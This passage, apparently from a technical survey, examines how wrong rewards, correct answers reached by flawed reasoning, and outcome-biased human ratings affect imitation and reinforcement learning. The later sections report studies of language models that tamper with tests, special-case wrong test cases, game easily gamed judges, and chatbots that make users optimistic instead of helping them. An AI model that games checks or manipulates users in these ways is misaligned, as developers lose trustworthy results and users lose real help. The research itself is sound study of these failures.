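In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) give the strongest evidence that wrong rewards may not matter. They replaced the rewards in existing datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained agents with five methods on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks, without collecting new data.

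Many of these agents did well. On recordings of a moderately skilled one-legged hopper, plain cloning scored 53.3. ATAC, a strongly pessimistic critic-based method, scored 84.8 with the true rewards, 94.0 when every reward was zero, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with reversed rewards.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner assigns a very low value to anything outside the data, so it favours policies predicted to stay within the data for a long time. The researchers call this preference a "survival instinct". If the recorded behaviour that lasts longest is also good behaviour, the learner acts well whatever rewards it receives.

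Their simplest example is a grid with a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learner penalizes rarely recorded actions in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action occurs in the recordings. It also treats any run shorter than the full length as having the lowest possible return. Going to the key and staying there is the safest way to avoid that outcome. The learner therefore found the same successful policy with all three wrong rewards, while plain cloning failed.

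The hopper data have a similar pattern. A recording ends when the hopper falls, so long recordings tend to have high returns. Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each fall when they used wrong rewards. Otherwise, the data would have included complete falls, and a learner could have stayed within the data by falling over.

Pessimism has to be strong enough to outweigh the wrong rewards. With a reward of −1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, surviving forever has a value of −100. ATAC's settings allowed estimated values to fall to −200 in this case, so leaving the data could look worse than surviving.

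### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove that a learner will do nearly as well as the best policy, and rarely leave the data, under three main conditions:

1. The data include every state and action that the best policy would visit.
2. The learner is pessimistic enough to perform well even if rewards outside the data are very low.
3. Among policies that stay within the data, any policy that nearly maximises the wrong reward also comes close to the best possible true return.

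The third condition is the most demanding. It holds for any reward if the best policy produced all the data, because the only way to stay within the data is to copy that policy. It can also hold when the demonstrators are poor, if longer runs are reliably better. But the condition comes close to assuming the result, and engineers have to judge whether it holds for each dataset.

The experiments also show where it fails. Every recording of the two-legged runner lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the runner moves, so survival does not distinguish good movement from bad. On the runner's mixture of medium and expert data, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with true rewards to 41.0 with reversed ones, well below the 67.9 from plain cloning. More varied data can make the problem worse, because they contain more ways to survive while behaving badly.

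The results for wrong rewards also depended somewhat on the true rewards. For most methods, Li and colleagues chose among as many as four settings per dataset by measuring the agents' true performance, which an engineer who had only the wrong rewards could not have done.

### Does weighted imitation share this robustness?

With constant rewards, weighted imitation is plain cloning, so it has no survival instinct. It copies recorded actions one step at a time, and a recorded action can still lead to a state the data do not cover.

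Reversed rewards are more harmful because they give the worst recorded actions the greatest weight. If the courier firm put the negative of each route's quality in the exponent at T = 20, the policy would take the motorway 31 per cent of the time and average 49.0 points, compared with 52 for plain cloning. If all the couriers in the data had taken the motorway, reversing the scores would not change the policy. By the covariance formula, no wrong reward can do harm in a state where the recorded actions are equally good.

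The IQL results provide a test, because IQL trains its policy by exponentially weighted imitation. The first four rows show normalised scores, and the last row shows the success rate at inserting a peg.

| Data | Plain cloning | IQL, true rewards | IQL, zeros | IQL, reversed rewards | ATAC, reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.9 | 108.4 | 108.3 | 107.8 |
| Runner, varied | 35.9 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 18.1 | 40.3 |
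| Hopper, varied | 26.7 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 63.0 | 91.5 |
| Peg insertion | 58% | 60% | 61% | 11% | 92% |

With zero rewards, IQL scored within 6 points of plain cloning on 12 of the 15 locomotion datasets. The largest gap was on the hopper's expert data, where IQL scored 66.7 and cloning scored 110.6. Deleting the final steps of falls probably caused much of that gap, since it reduced IQL's score there to 24.3 even with true rewards.

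With reversed rewards, IQL did worse than cloning on ten of the 15 datasets. It matched cloning on the walker's expert data, which contain few bad actions to select. It is less clear why IQL did better than cloning on the medium hopper data. Its hopper stayed upright for longer (631 steps against 541), perhaps because the reversed reward favoured slower and more stable movement.

The contrast is clearest in peg insertion, where reversing the rewards raised ATAC's success rate from 82 to 92 per cent but lowered IQL's from 60 to 11 per cent on the same data. The robustness Li and colleagues found therefore seems to come mainly from strong pessimism about the future, which weighted imitation alone does not provide.

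Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Shin, Dragan and Brown in which AWR also learned well from zero or random rewards on locomotion data. Cloning would explain the result with zero rewards. Random rewards may have helped because they average 0.5 per step, so a run that lasts twice as long earns about twice as much. On the hopper, this rewards staying upright. In the peg task, successful runs end early and failures continue for 500 steps, so random rewards favour failure, and IQL's success rate fell to 34 per cent.

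### Wrong rewards as a control

Li and colleagues recommend training every method on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to find out how much of its performance depends on the rewards. They summarise the answer in a measure of how favourable the data are:

J*/(J* − lowest score with zero, random or reversed rewards),

where J* is an estimate of the best possible score. The measure is infinite if the lowest score reaches J*. If J* is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the runner's mixture of medium and expert data. A good score on the hopper data is therefore weak evidence that a method makes good use of rewards.

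The control can also reveal that a policy's behavior hardly depends on the rewards in its training data. On the same runner data, Decision Transformer scored 78.8 with true rewards and 78.3 with reversed ones, even though the team requested returns typical of the worst runs in the reversed case.

In weighted imitation, equal weights correspond to zero rewards, shuffled weights to random rewards, and weights computed from the negative of each score to reversed rewards. If training with the real scores works no better than training with equal or shuffled weights, the scores have not helped. If reversing the scores also does no harm, the recorded actions may be about equally good, or the scores may be unrelated to quality.

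These controls would not have caught the error in Robometer's scores. The scores contained enough information about the task to raise the success rate, so they would probably have done better than equal, shuffled and reversed scores. Luo and colleagues found the wrong-drawer failures by counting them separately, using the simulator's record of which drawer had moved.

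## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A success label can be right about the result and still reward faulty reasoning. A program can check a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem exactly, but the reasoning before it may contain a guess or a mistake. A model that trains on the whole solution copies the mistake too.

### Rejection sampling and STaR

Developers often improve a language model by *rejection sampling*:

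1. The model writes many solutions to each problem.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer passes a check and discards the rest.
3. The model trains on the kept solutions by plain cloning, so every token (a word or part of a word) counts as a correct action.

This is weighted imitation with weights of 1 and 0. Russo lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier method STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) among the systems that use it. STaR trains a model on its own explanations that led to correct answers. When the model can't solve a problem, STaR shows it the correct answer, asks for an explanation that leads to that answer, and trains on the explanation as if there had been no hint.

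Russo's guarantee covers this method. Text generation has no random transitions, but a model can still get lucky if it guesses correctly, if two errors cancel, or if a weak test accepts a wrong program. The learner can reproduce a lucky guess on a training problem, because the guess is only a choice of words, but the guess won't help with the next problem. If developers want a model that can solve new problems, a correct answer is only a proxy for sound reasoning.

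### How many false passes get through

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning and always pass, while the other 80 per cent are unsound and pass 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 20 sound and 8 unsound ones pass, so 8 of the 28 kept solutions, or 29 per cent, are unsound. This share grows quickly on harder problems, where sound attempts are rarer.

| Sound attempts | Attempts that pass | Unsound share of those kept |
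|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 20% | 28% | 29% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 66% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 91% |

A weaker check also raises the share of kept solutions that are unsound. If the problem has four answer options and unsound attempts pass 25 per cent of the time, half of the kept solutions in the 20 per cent case are unsound.

The share of unsound data also depends on how many solutions a team keeps. Suppose a team attempts the problems in the top and bottom rows of the table equally often. If it keeps every solution that passes, 23 per cent of its data are unsound, compared with 50 per cent if it keeps one solution per problem to balance the dataset.

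Filtering still improves the data in every row. It multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound solutions by the ratio of their pass rates, which is 10 here. In the main example, one round changes the ratio from 1:4 to 10:4, and a second round with fresh attempts would change it to 100:4 if unsound attempts still passed only 10 per cent of the time. But the filter also selects among unsound methods, keeping more of those that pass most often, such as recalling a memorised answer. If the remaining unsound attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, each round improves the ratio by a factor of only 1.1.

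### Measured rates

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for faulty steps in solutions where three other models had reached the correct answer. It found them in 20 to 40 per cent of these solutions.

Human annotators found the same problem in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They checked solutions step by step and ignored minor slips that did not affect the answer. For the model tested on three benchmarks, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose with difficulty, as the table shows. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general model with 70 billion, so larger models did not always reason more soundly. The study did not include models trained to reason at length.

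In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of the time on 32 questions chosen because a small model had answered each correctly at least once, but always through faulty reasoning. Among the leading models' correct answers, 4 of 29 from GPT-5 relied on faulty reasoning, as did 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the questions were selected this way, these figures are not estimates of the models' usual rates.

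Some of the flaws were mild. The most common kind in the small model's solutions was taking a step without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. The "miracle steps" of the title are more serious, because the correct result appears without justification after a confused or invalid derivation.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling these answers. They made it answer without any working and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers. It was for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of the problems with other flaws. The difference is consistent with recall, but it does not prove that recall caused the miracle steps.

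### What training on flawed solutions does

Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning with the same kind of answer check. This method is closely related to rejection sampling, but it lowers the probability of failed solutions as well as raising that of correct ones.

Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training about 30 per cent of the solutions that reached the correct answer had flawed reasoning. When they treated these flawed solutions as failures, the model learned more slowly at first but then did clearly better on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model learn while it can rarely produce sound ones, but hold it back later.

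Mang and colleagues compared a reward for correct answers with a reward for reasoning that met a list of criteria written for each problem. They gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at every 2024 AIME problem. The share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution was 26.7 per cent with the answer reward and 62.6 per cent with the criteria reward. Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, while harmless calculation errors became more common, probably because the solutions were longer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, scored the examples used to train the reward model and judged the final solutions, so any systematic errors it made could have affected every stage. A manual check found no sign that its judgements were biased towards the criteria reward.

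Flawed examples can affect a model even when they are rare. *Countdown-Code* gives models arithmetic puzzles and access to the program that tests their answers, so they can either solve a puzzle or tamper with the test. Models learned to tamper after fine-tuning on data in which as little as 1 per cent of the examples contained tampering.

### Checking answers and checking steps

Comparing a final answer with the correct one takes almost no work, but it accepts every solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Checking each step can catch these solutions, but it takes more work and introduces its own errors.

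Checkers are often too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many caught most flawed solutions but also rejected many good ones, for faults as small as an unsimplified fraction. Stronger models were more accurate but too slow to use during training, so the team trained a 4-billion-parameter checker on examples labelled by a larger model.

Mang and colleagues compared three small checkers by F1 score, which is high only if a checker finds most flawed solutions and raises few false alarms. A standard step-by-step reward model scored 0.38, a model given a list of common flaws scored 0.55, and their own checker, which used criteria written for each problem, scored 0.69. Of the solutions their checker gave full marks, 17.6 per cent were still flawed. Writing the criteria took one call to Gemini per problem. They estimate that having Gemini score every step of ten 20-step solutions would have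 taken about 200 calls per problem.

An imperfect checker leaves a larger share of unsound solutions on harder problems. Suppose a checker rejects 80 per cent of unsound solutions and 20 per cent of sound ones. Applied after the answer check, it would reduce the unsound share of the remaining solutions from 29 to 9 per cent in the main example, and from 91 to 71 per cent on a problem where 1 per cent of attempts are sound.

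Strict selection with a step-level reward model can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a method that generates several solutions per problem and uses such a model to help choose four for training. As the number generated rose from 4 to 16, test accuracy first rose and then fell. When the step scores were used only to choose among correct solutions, accuracy did not fall until the number exceeded 12. Checking answers probably limited the damage by excluding wrong solutions with high step scores.

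Formal proof avoids these errors. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, so an accepted proof contains no invalid steps. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, or the proof may establish the wrong statement.

### When the baseline is the group's average

Many reasoning models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, typically 4 to 16, and each answer's estimated advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this method can give a poor answer a positive advantage.

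Noise in a group's average reward is one cause of advantages with the wrong sign. Suppose a model's average reward on a question is −0.9, so an answer with a reward of −1 is slightly worse than usual. If the rest of the group happens to score badly and the group's average is −1.125, that answer gets an advantage of +0.125, and training makes it more likely. This noise can't reverse the sign when rewards are only 0 or 1, because a failed answer never scores above the average.

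With graded rewards, a failed answer can also have a positive advantage even when the model's average reward is estimated without noise, because a mild failure can score above that average. Garg and colleagues trained models to judge which of two solutions was correct, with a reward of −1 for a mild misjudgment and −2 for a confident one. In one batch from early in training, 18 per cent of all answers were failures with a positive advantage. The positive-advantage rule would copy these answers, while rejection sampling would discard them.

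Their correction replaces the baseline with

max(lowest reward for a correct answer, group average).

With a threshold of 0, the answer that scored −1 gets an advantage of −1 instead of +0.125. The benefits were small and mixed. After training on programming problems, models using the new method averaged 65.5 per cent on new programming problems, compared with 67.1 for ordinary GRPO, and 61.7 per cent on mathematics, compared with 60.2. After training on mathematics, the new method was 1.5 points worse than GRPO on mathematics and 0.2 points better on programming. Replacing the group average with a learned critic does not fully solve the problem, since *Start Classifying* (2026) finds that a critic's calibration errors also distort advantages.

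Ding and colleagues deliberately use the relative baseline to reinforce flawed solutions only while the model still needs them to make progress. They give sound solutions a reward of 1, solutions that reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning 0, and wrong solutions −1. A flawed solution then has a positive advantage when wrong solutions outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage when sound ones outnumber wrong ones.

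### Perfect labels and bad habits

Even a filter that makes no mistakes about the final output can pass on unwanted behaviour. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) showed this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by cheating, with a special case for the wrong one.

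The experiment had three steps:

1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It cheated in 28 per cent of them.
2. The team generated ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. A language model did the first check, and manual inspection caught two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 solutions.
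3. The team deleted the instruction to cheat and trained the model on the honest solutions, including their reasoning.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the team left the instruction in the training data, cheating fell.

The filter removed cheating programs but did not remove reasoning about cheating. In half of the kept solutions, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning. It stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent and noted that a test was wrong in 20 per cent. In one solution, the model planned to return the wrong number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote a correct program.

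This does not contradict Russo's guarantee. An exact copy of the kept solutions would never cheat, but 146 examples cannot determine a model's behaviour exactly. The model apparently learned the solutions' attention to tests more strongly than their honest endings. The effect also depends on how often a model cheated before training. Training on the same solutions increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. In every case, cheating remained more common than after training with the instruction left in.

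For rejection sampling, the result means that if the model will copy a whole run, both the run's final output and the conditions under which the model wrote it matter. STaR's hints create a similar mismatch, because the model writes an explanation after seeing the answer and then learns to produce that explanation without seeing the answer.

The evidence comes only from one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* says that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The team did not train a model on the programs alone, a test that would have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning.

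A mismatch between the prompt used to generate an answer and the prompt used in training can also be useful. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and a judge selected the best by an easily gamed measure, such as length or keywords. Ordinary training on the selected answers made the model game such measures more. When the researchers added an invitation to game the measure during training only, the model gamed such measures less than it had originally.

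### Evidence that answer checks still help

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Filtering helped in the worked example under the same condition. The proof gives the direction of each update, but the rates at which sound and unsound reasoning reach the correct answer could still converge as training continues.

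They also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with answer-only rewards. A problem counted as solved if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning, according to a smaller judge model. The trained model did better at every K up to 1,024. On the usual measure, which ignores the reasoning, untrained models often catch up when K is large. Lucky passes could explain this. If each unsound attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing, 64 of them have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one pass.

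This result is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that a constant 30 per cent of correct solutions were flawed. If accuracy rises from 40 to 80 per cent and that share stays the same, sound solutions rise from 28 to 56 per cent of all attempts. Flawed correct solutions also double, from 12 to 24 per cent, while wrong answers fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

The gains can be large enough to outweigh a high rate of false passes. In *Start Classifying*, reinforcement learning with answer-only rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 4.6 to 15.9 per cent. Even if 40 per cent of the trained model's correct answers came from flawed reasoning and none of the original model's did, training would still have doubled the rate of sound solutions.

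## Outcome bias in human judgments and in the labels they produce

A human rater can judge the decisions in a demonstration separately from its result, which a check of the final answer can't do. But people tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, even if they know the result was due to chance. Ratings made after a run ends can therefore still reflect luck.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

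*Outcome bias* is judging a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision. A rater may accept that a courier had a 30 per cent chance of light traffic and still think better of the courier if traffic happened to be light.

*Hindsight bias* affects the estimated probability instead. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a story had ended rated that ending as more probable than people who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A rater with this bias would say that the courier should have expected light traffic. The two biases can add up, because a rater who overestimates the chance of success will also think better of the decision.

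Using the outcome to judge a decision can also be reasonable. Suppose that 92 per cent of patients survive an operation if their physician chose it carefully and 80 per cent survive if the physician was careless, and that a judge initially considers a careful and a careless choice equally likely. If the patient dies, the probability that the physician was careless rises from 50 to 71 per cent. If the patient survives, it falls to 47 per cent. A judge who already knows that the physician was careful learns nothing about the decision from either result.

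### Why outcomes should not count

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, set out when an outcome is irrelevant. Their argument has three premises:

1. The quality of a decision depends on what the decision-maker knew at the time.
2. The decision-maker did not know the outcome at the time.
3. The judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities.

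It follows that the outcome tells the judge nothing new about the decision, so the rating should be the same whatever happened.

Some people would reject the first premise, for example because they think punishing bad results deters carelessness. The premise is natural for weighted imitation, because the learner will face new chance events when it copies the action.

The third premise is the most likely to fail. Baron and Hershey call facts that only the decision-maker knows "actor information", and they agree that outcomes are useful evidence when there is a lot of this information. The couriers' unrecorded traffic report was actor information, and so is what a robot operator feels through the controls if the rater sees only a video.

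A judge can also learn about the odds from outcomes. Drawing a red card from an unfamiliar deck is evidence that the deck contains many red cards, but the same draw from an ordinary deck adds nothing to what the judge already knows about its contents. Such evidence applies to every use of an option. If a lucky shortcut persuades a rater that shortcuts are better than they seemed, the rater should also raise the scores of the unlucky shortcuts.

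### Baron and Hershey's experiments

To test for outcome bias, Baron and Hershey had to make the third premise true. They told their subjects the probabilities and said that the decision-maker had no other relevant information. Most of the subjects were students at the University of Pennsylvania.

| Experiment | Subjects | What they judged | Average effect of a better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | +0.7 |
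| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | +3.5 to +5.0 |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles, from −30 to 30 | +9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | +2.9 |
| 5 | 111 | Another student's choice of card decks | More willing to let the student choose again |

In one case from the first experiment, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Subjects rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each subject rated both versions, which were placed apart in the questionnaire. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect of the outcome.

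Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still showed outcome bias, as did all four subjects who believed they had ignored the outcome.

The second experiment tested one explanation, that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it fits. A death on the operating table, for example, would make the risk of death seem a stronger objection to surgery. Subjects rated the importance of the arguments for and against each decision. Good outcomes made the favourable arguments seem more important when a physician had decided on surgery. They did not have this effect when the patient had decided or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

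Subjects might have suspected that a real physician knew more than the questionnaire told them. The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person deciding could not know more about the odds than the subjects did. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. Subjects rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on what the rejected option would have brought. They rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

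In the fourth experiment, the physician who made the decision did not perform the procedure, so surgical skill could not explain the outcome bias. The bias remained when Baron and Hershey excluded ratings from subjects who thought that outcomes should count. It also affected predictions of the physician's future competence, which were 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after a good outcome.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to copying, because in one version the subjects preferred the worse decision-maker. Another student draws a card from one of two decks, and a red card wins $20 for both the student and the subject. One deck is half red, and the other is a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. The student draws from the mystery deck, puts the card back and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is a mistake after a red card, because the mystery deck now looks more promising,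 but it is the right choice after a black card. Some subjects read that the student won both times, and others that the student lost both times.

Of the 29 subjects who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The subjects were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision-making.

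### A larger replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, then repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes or repeat an earlier answer.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
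|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and psychologists usually consider a d of 0.8 large. The 95 per cent intervals were 0.94 to 1.26 for the physician and 0.62 to 0.93 for the patient. Ratings also varied nearly twice as much after failure as after success, so people seem to disagree about how much a bad result should count against a decision.

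Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count. They showed the bias too, with an effect size of 0.64, although the interval for such a small group is wide (0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, unlike the students Baron and Hershey had asked. Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so the rating may have influenced their answer. Even so, a team that asks for a "quality" score can't assume that raters will take it to mean the quality of the decision.

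The replication used a single medical case. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show how much of the difference came from credit for success and how much from blame for failure. This distinction matters for a filter that keeps only the highest scores, because credit for success can raise a poor decision's score above the threshold.

### Coaches and football players

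Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how professional basketball coaches, who are experienced and have a lot at stake, react to narrow results. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one. According to *The Blame Game*, an account in Behavioral Scientist by one of the three economists, the two kinds of team also win nearly the same share of their previous five games and their next five. Yet across more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

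Coaches also responded to luck. When opponents scored 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70, the chance of a change in the next game rose by about half a percentage point. Free throws are unopposed, so the other team can do little about them, and betting markets could not predict which team would shoot them better. An earlier version of Lefgren and colleagues' research, on American football, found that coaches revised their attacking strategy even when the defence was at fault.

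The overreaction appears to cause extra losses, about one per team per season according to an estimate reported by BYU, the economists' university. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the pattern in the NBA and found it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, though the pattern has weakened over time. However, a line-up change doesn't necessarily show that a coach thinks worse of the players, since some coaches may make changes after a loss because fans and owners expect them to.

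Football ratings are closer to the scores a rater might give a demonstration, since a journalist watches a whole match and then grades each player. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) looked at shots that hit the goal frame, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball goes in. Of these shots, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to their article in The Conversation. They compared scoring and non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of each other and found no visible difference in the players' performance. The scorers still got much higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match. According to Page's university (UTS, 2019), the goal helped most if it was critical to the result or if the player was not yet established.

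The extra playing time is harder to defend than the higher rating, because the scorers did not go on to play better. A journalist might justify the rating by saying that the goal helped the team.

### From a biased rating to a copied action

Human labels can bring luck into weighted imitation in two ways. In the first, an operator marks a robot's run as a success because the robot finished the task. The operator shows no outcome bias, and luck enters only when the training program uses the label as a score. In the second, a rater is asked how well somebody acted, and the rating can reflect both the decision and the rater's reaction to the result.

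Suppose the courier firm pays raters to score deliveries out of 10. Raters who judge blind, knowing the route and the odds but not the result, give the motorway 6 and the shortcut 4. If they see the result first, a good one adds 3 to the score and a poor one removes 1.5, while the motorway's usual 60 points change nothing. A lucky shortcut then gets 7 and an unlucky one 2.5, so the shortcut's average is

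4 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 3.85.

The average ratings still put the routes in the right order, with a slightly wider gap than before, but the highest individual ratings all belong to shortcuts. The table shows the learned policy's average points with unlimited data. Plain cloning averages 52.

| Use of the ratings | Blind ratings | Ratings made after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 53.6 | 53.7 |
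| Exponential weights, T = 1 | 58.1 | 52.7 |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.5 | 59.7 | 49.0 |
| Keep ratings of 6 or more | 60.0 | 56.3 |
| Keep ratings of 7 or more | No deliveries kept | 44.0 |

A firm that checked its raters by comparing the average score for each route would find nothing wrong. If it then kept only ratings of 7 or more, it would train on lucky shortcuts alone and get the worst possible policy.

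For a filter to keep only the worse action, the credit for a good result must exceed the difference between the blind ratings. Here the credit is 3 points and the difference is 2. These figures assume a strong bias, with good and poor results rated 4.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the replication, the difference for physicians was 1.36 points on a scale that spans 6, about half as large relative to the scale. If both adjustments were halved, a lucky shortcut would score 5.5, and no threshold could keep it while excluding the motorway. The reversal could still happen between two routes whose blind ratings were only a point apart.

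### The step nobody measured

Baron and Hershey, Aiyer and colleagues and the sports economists measured ratings, line-ups and playing time, but none trained a policy. The claim that outcome bias makes weighted imitation copy worse actions is an inference from their results and the weighting formula. Their studies also don't show how strong the bias is among people who rate robot runs. Those raters may watch hundreds of attempts at the same task and learn the odds much better than someone who reads about one operation.

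Research on learning from human comparisons comes closer. In this method, people see two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer, and a program infers a reward function from their answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that most such programs assume people prefer the stretch with more total reward. A person who did so would favour a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues propose a model based on *regret* instead:

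regret = sum over the steps of (value of the best action − value of the action taken).

Both values are averages over chance, assuming the best possible play afterwards, so a lucky result does not reduce regret. The regret model predicted people's answers better than total reward did, and the program learned better policies with it. However, the human data came from a delivery game without chance events, so they can't show whether people judge the decision or the result when the two differ. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

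### Ways to reduce the bias

Telling raters to ignore the outcome is probably not enough, since people who agreed that it should not count were still influenced by it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested two wordings of the preference question. They added tunnels to the delivery game that send the vehicle to a random place, so a sensible move can end badly. One group of ten people answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another ten answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording moved the answers slightly towards the regret model, but the shift was not statistically significant. Policies trained on the second group's answers were near-optimal more often than those trained on the first group's, but only with larger datasets.

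A third wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it unintentionally moved their answers significantly towards regret. A team that changes the wording of a question should therefore test the effect before relying on it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught people to calculate regret. The training brought people's answers closer to the regret model in the game they had trained on, but not in a new game, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. Neither game had chance events, so these experiments do not test whether the training reduces outcome bias.

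The most direct remedy is to collect the rating before showing the result. A program can stop the video when the courier chooses a route, ask for a score and play the rest afterwards if the firm also needs a success label. This is easy when a run contains one important decision. In a long robot task, each new frame shows how the previous movement turned out, so the program would have to stop many times. Some actions are also hard to judge before their results appear. For example, a firm grasp and a weak one may look the same until the object slips.

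Raters can also judge the plan. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others, who found that outcome bias shrank when people considered a decision-maker's intentions before giving their evaluation. A courier could record the chosen route and the reason for it before leaving. The record would also reveal things only the courier knew, such as a traffic report, which would bring Baron and Hershey's third premise closer to being true. This approach suits deliberate choices. A robot operator could explain the choice of grip but probably not each movement of the wrist, and the learner copies the movements whether or not they match the plan.

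Adding raters who share the bias does not help and can make the policy worse. Suppose individual ratings of the couriers also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the firm keeps the top fifth of deliveries.

| Raters per delivery | Motorway share, blind ratings | Motorway share, ratings made after the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 63% |
| 9 | Almost 100% | 38% |

Averaging nine ratings removes most of the random variation but not the extra credit raters give for good results. Many motorway deliveries that reach the top fifth because a single rater happened to be generous drop out when nine ratings are averaged, and lucky shortcuts take their places. Agreement among raters who have all seen the result is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are sound, and ratings from several people who haven't seen it are much more useful.

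### When raters need to see the outcome

Hiding the outcome can also do harm, because a rater who doesn't know what happened has to guess and may guess wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this is a problem for chatbots that give advice. Developers often train these chatbots on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation. Those ratings depend on what users expect to happen next, and the chatbot can influence their expectations. Training can then favour a chatbot that makes people optimistic over one that helps them.

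Their main test is a simulated shop. The chatbot can see a table of product features and the customer can't. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, and has to ask which models have it. Liang and colleagues score the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
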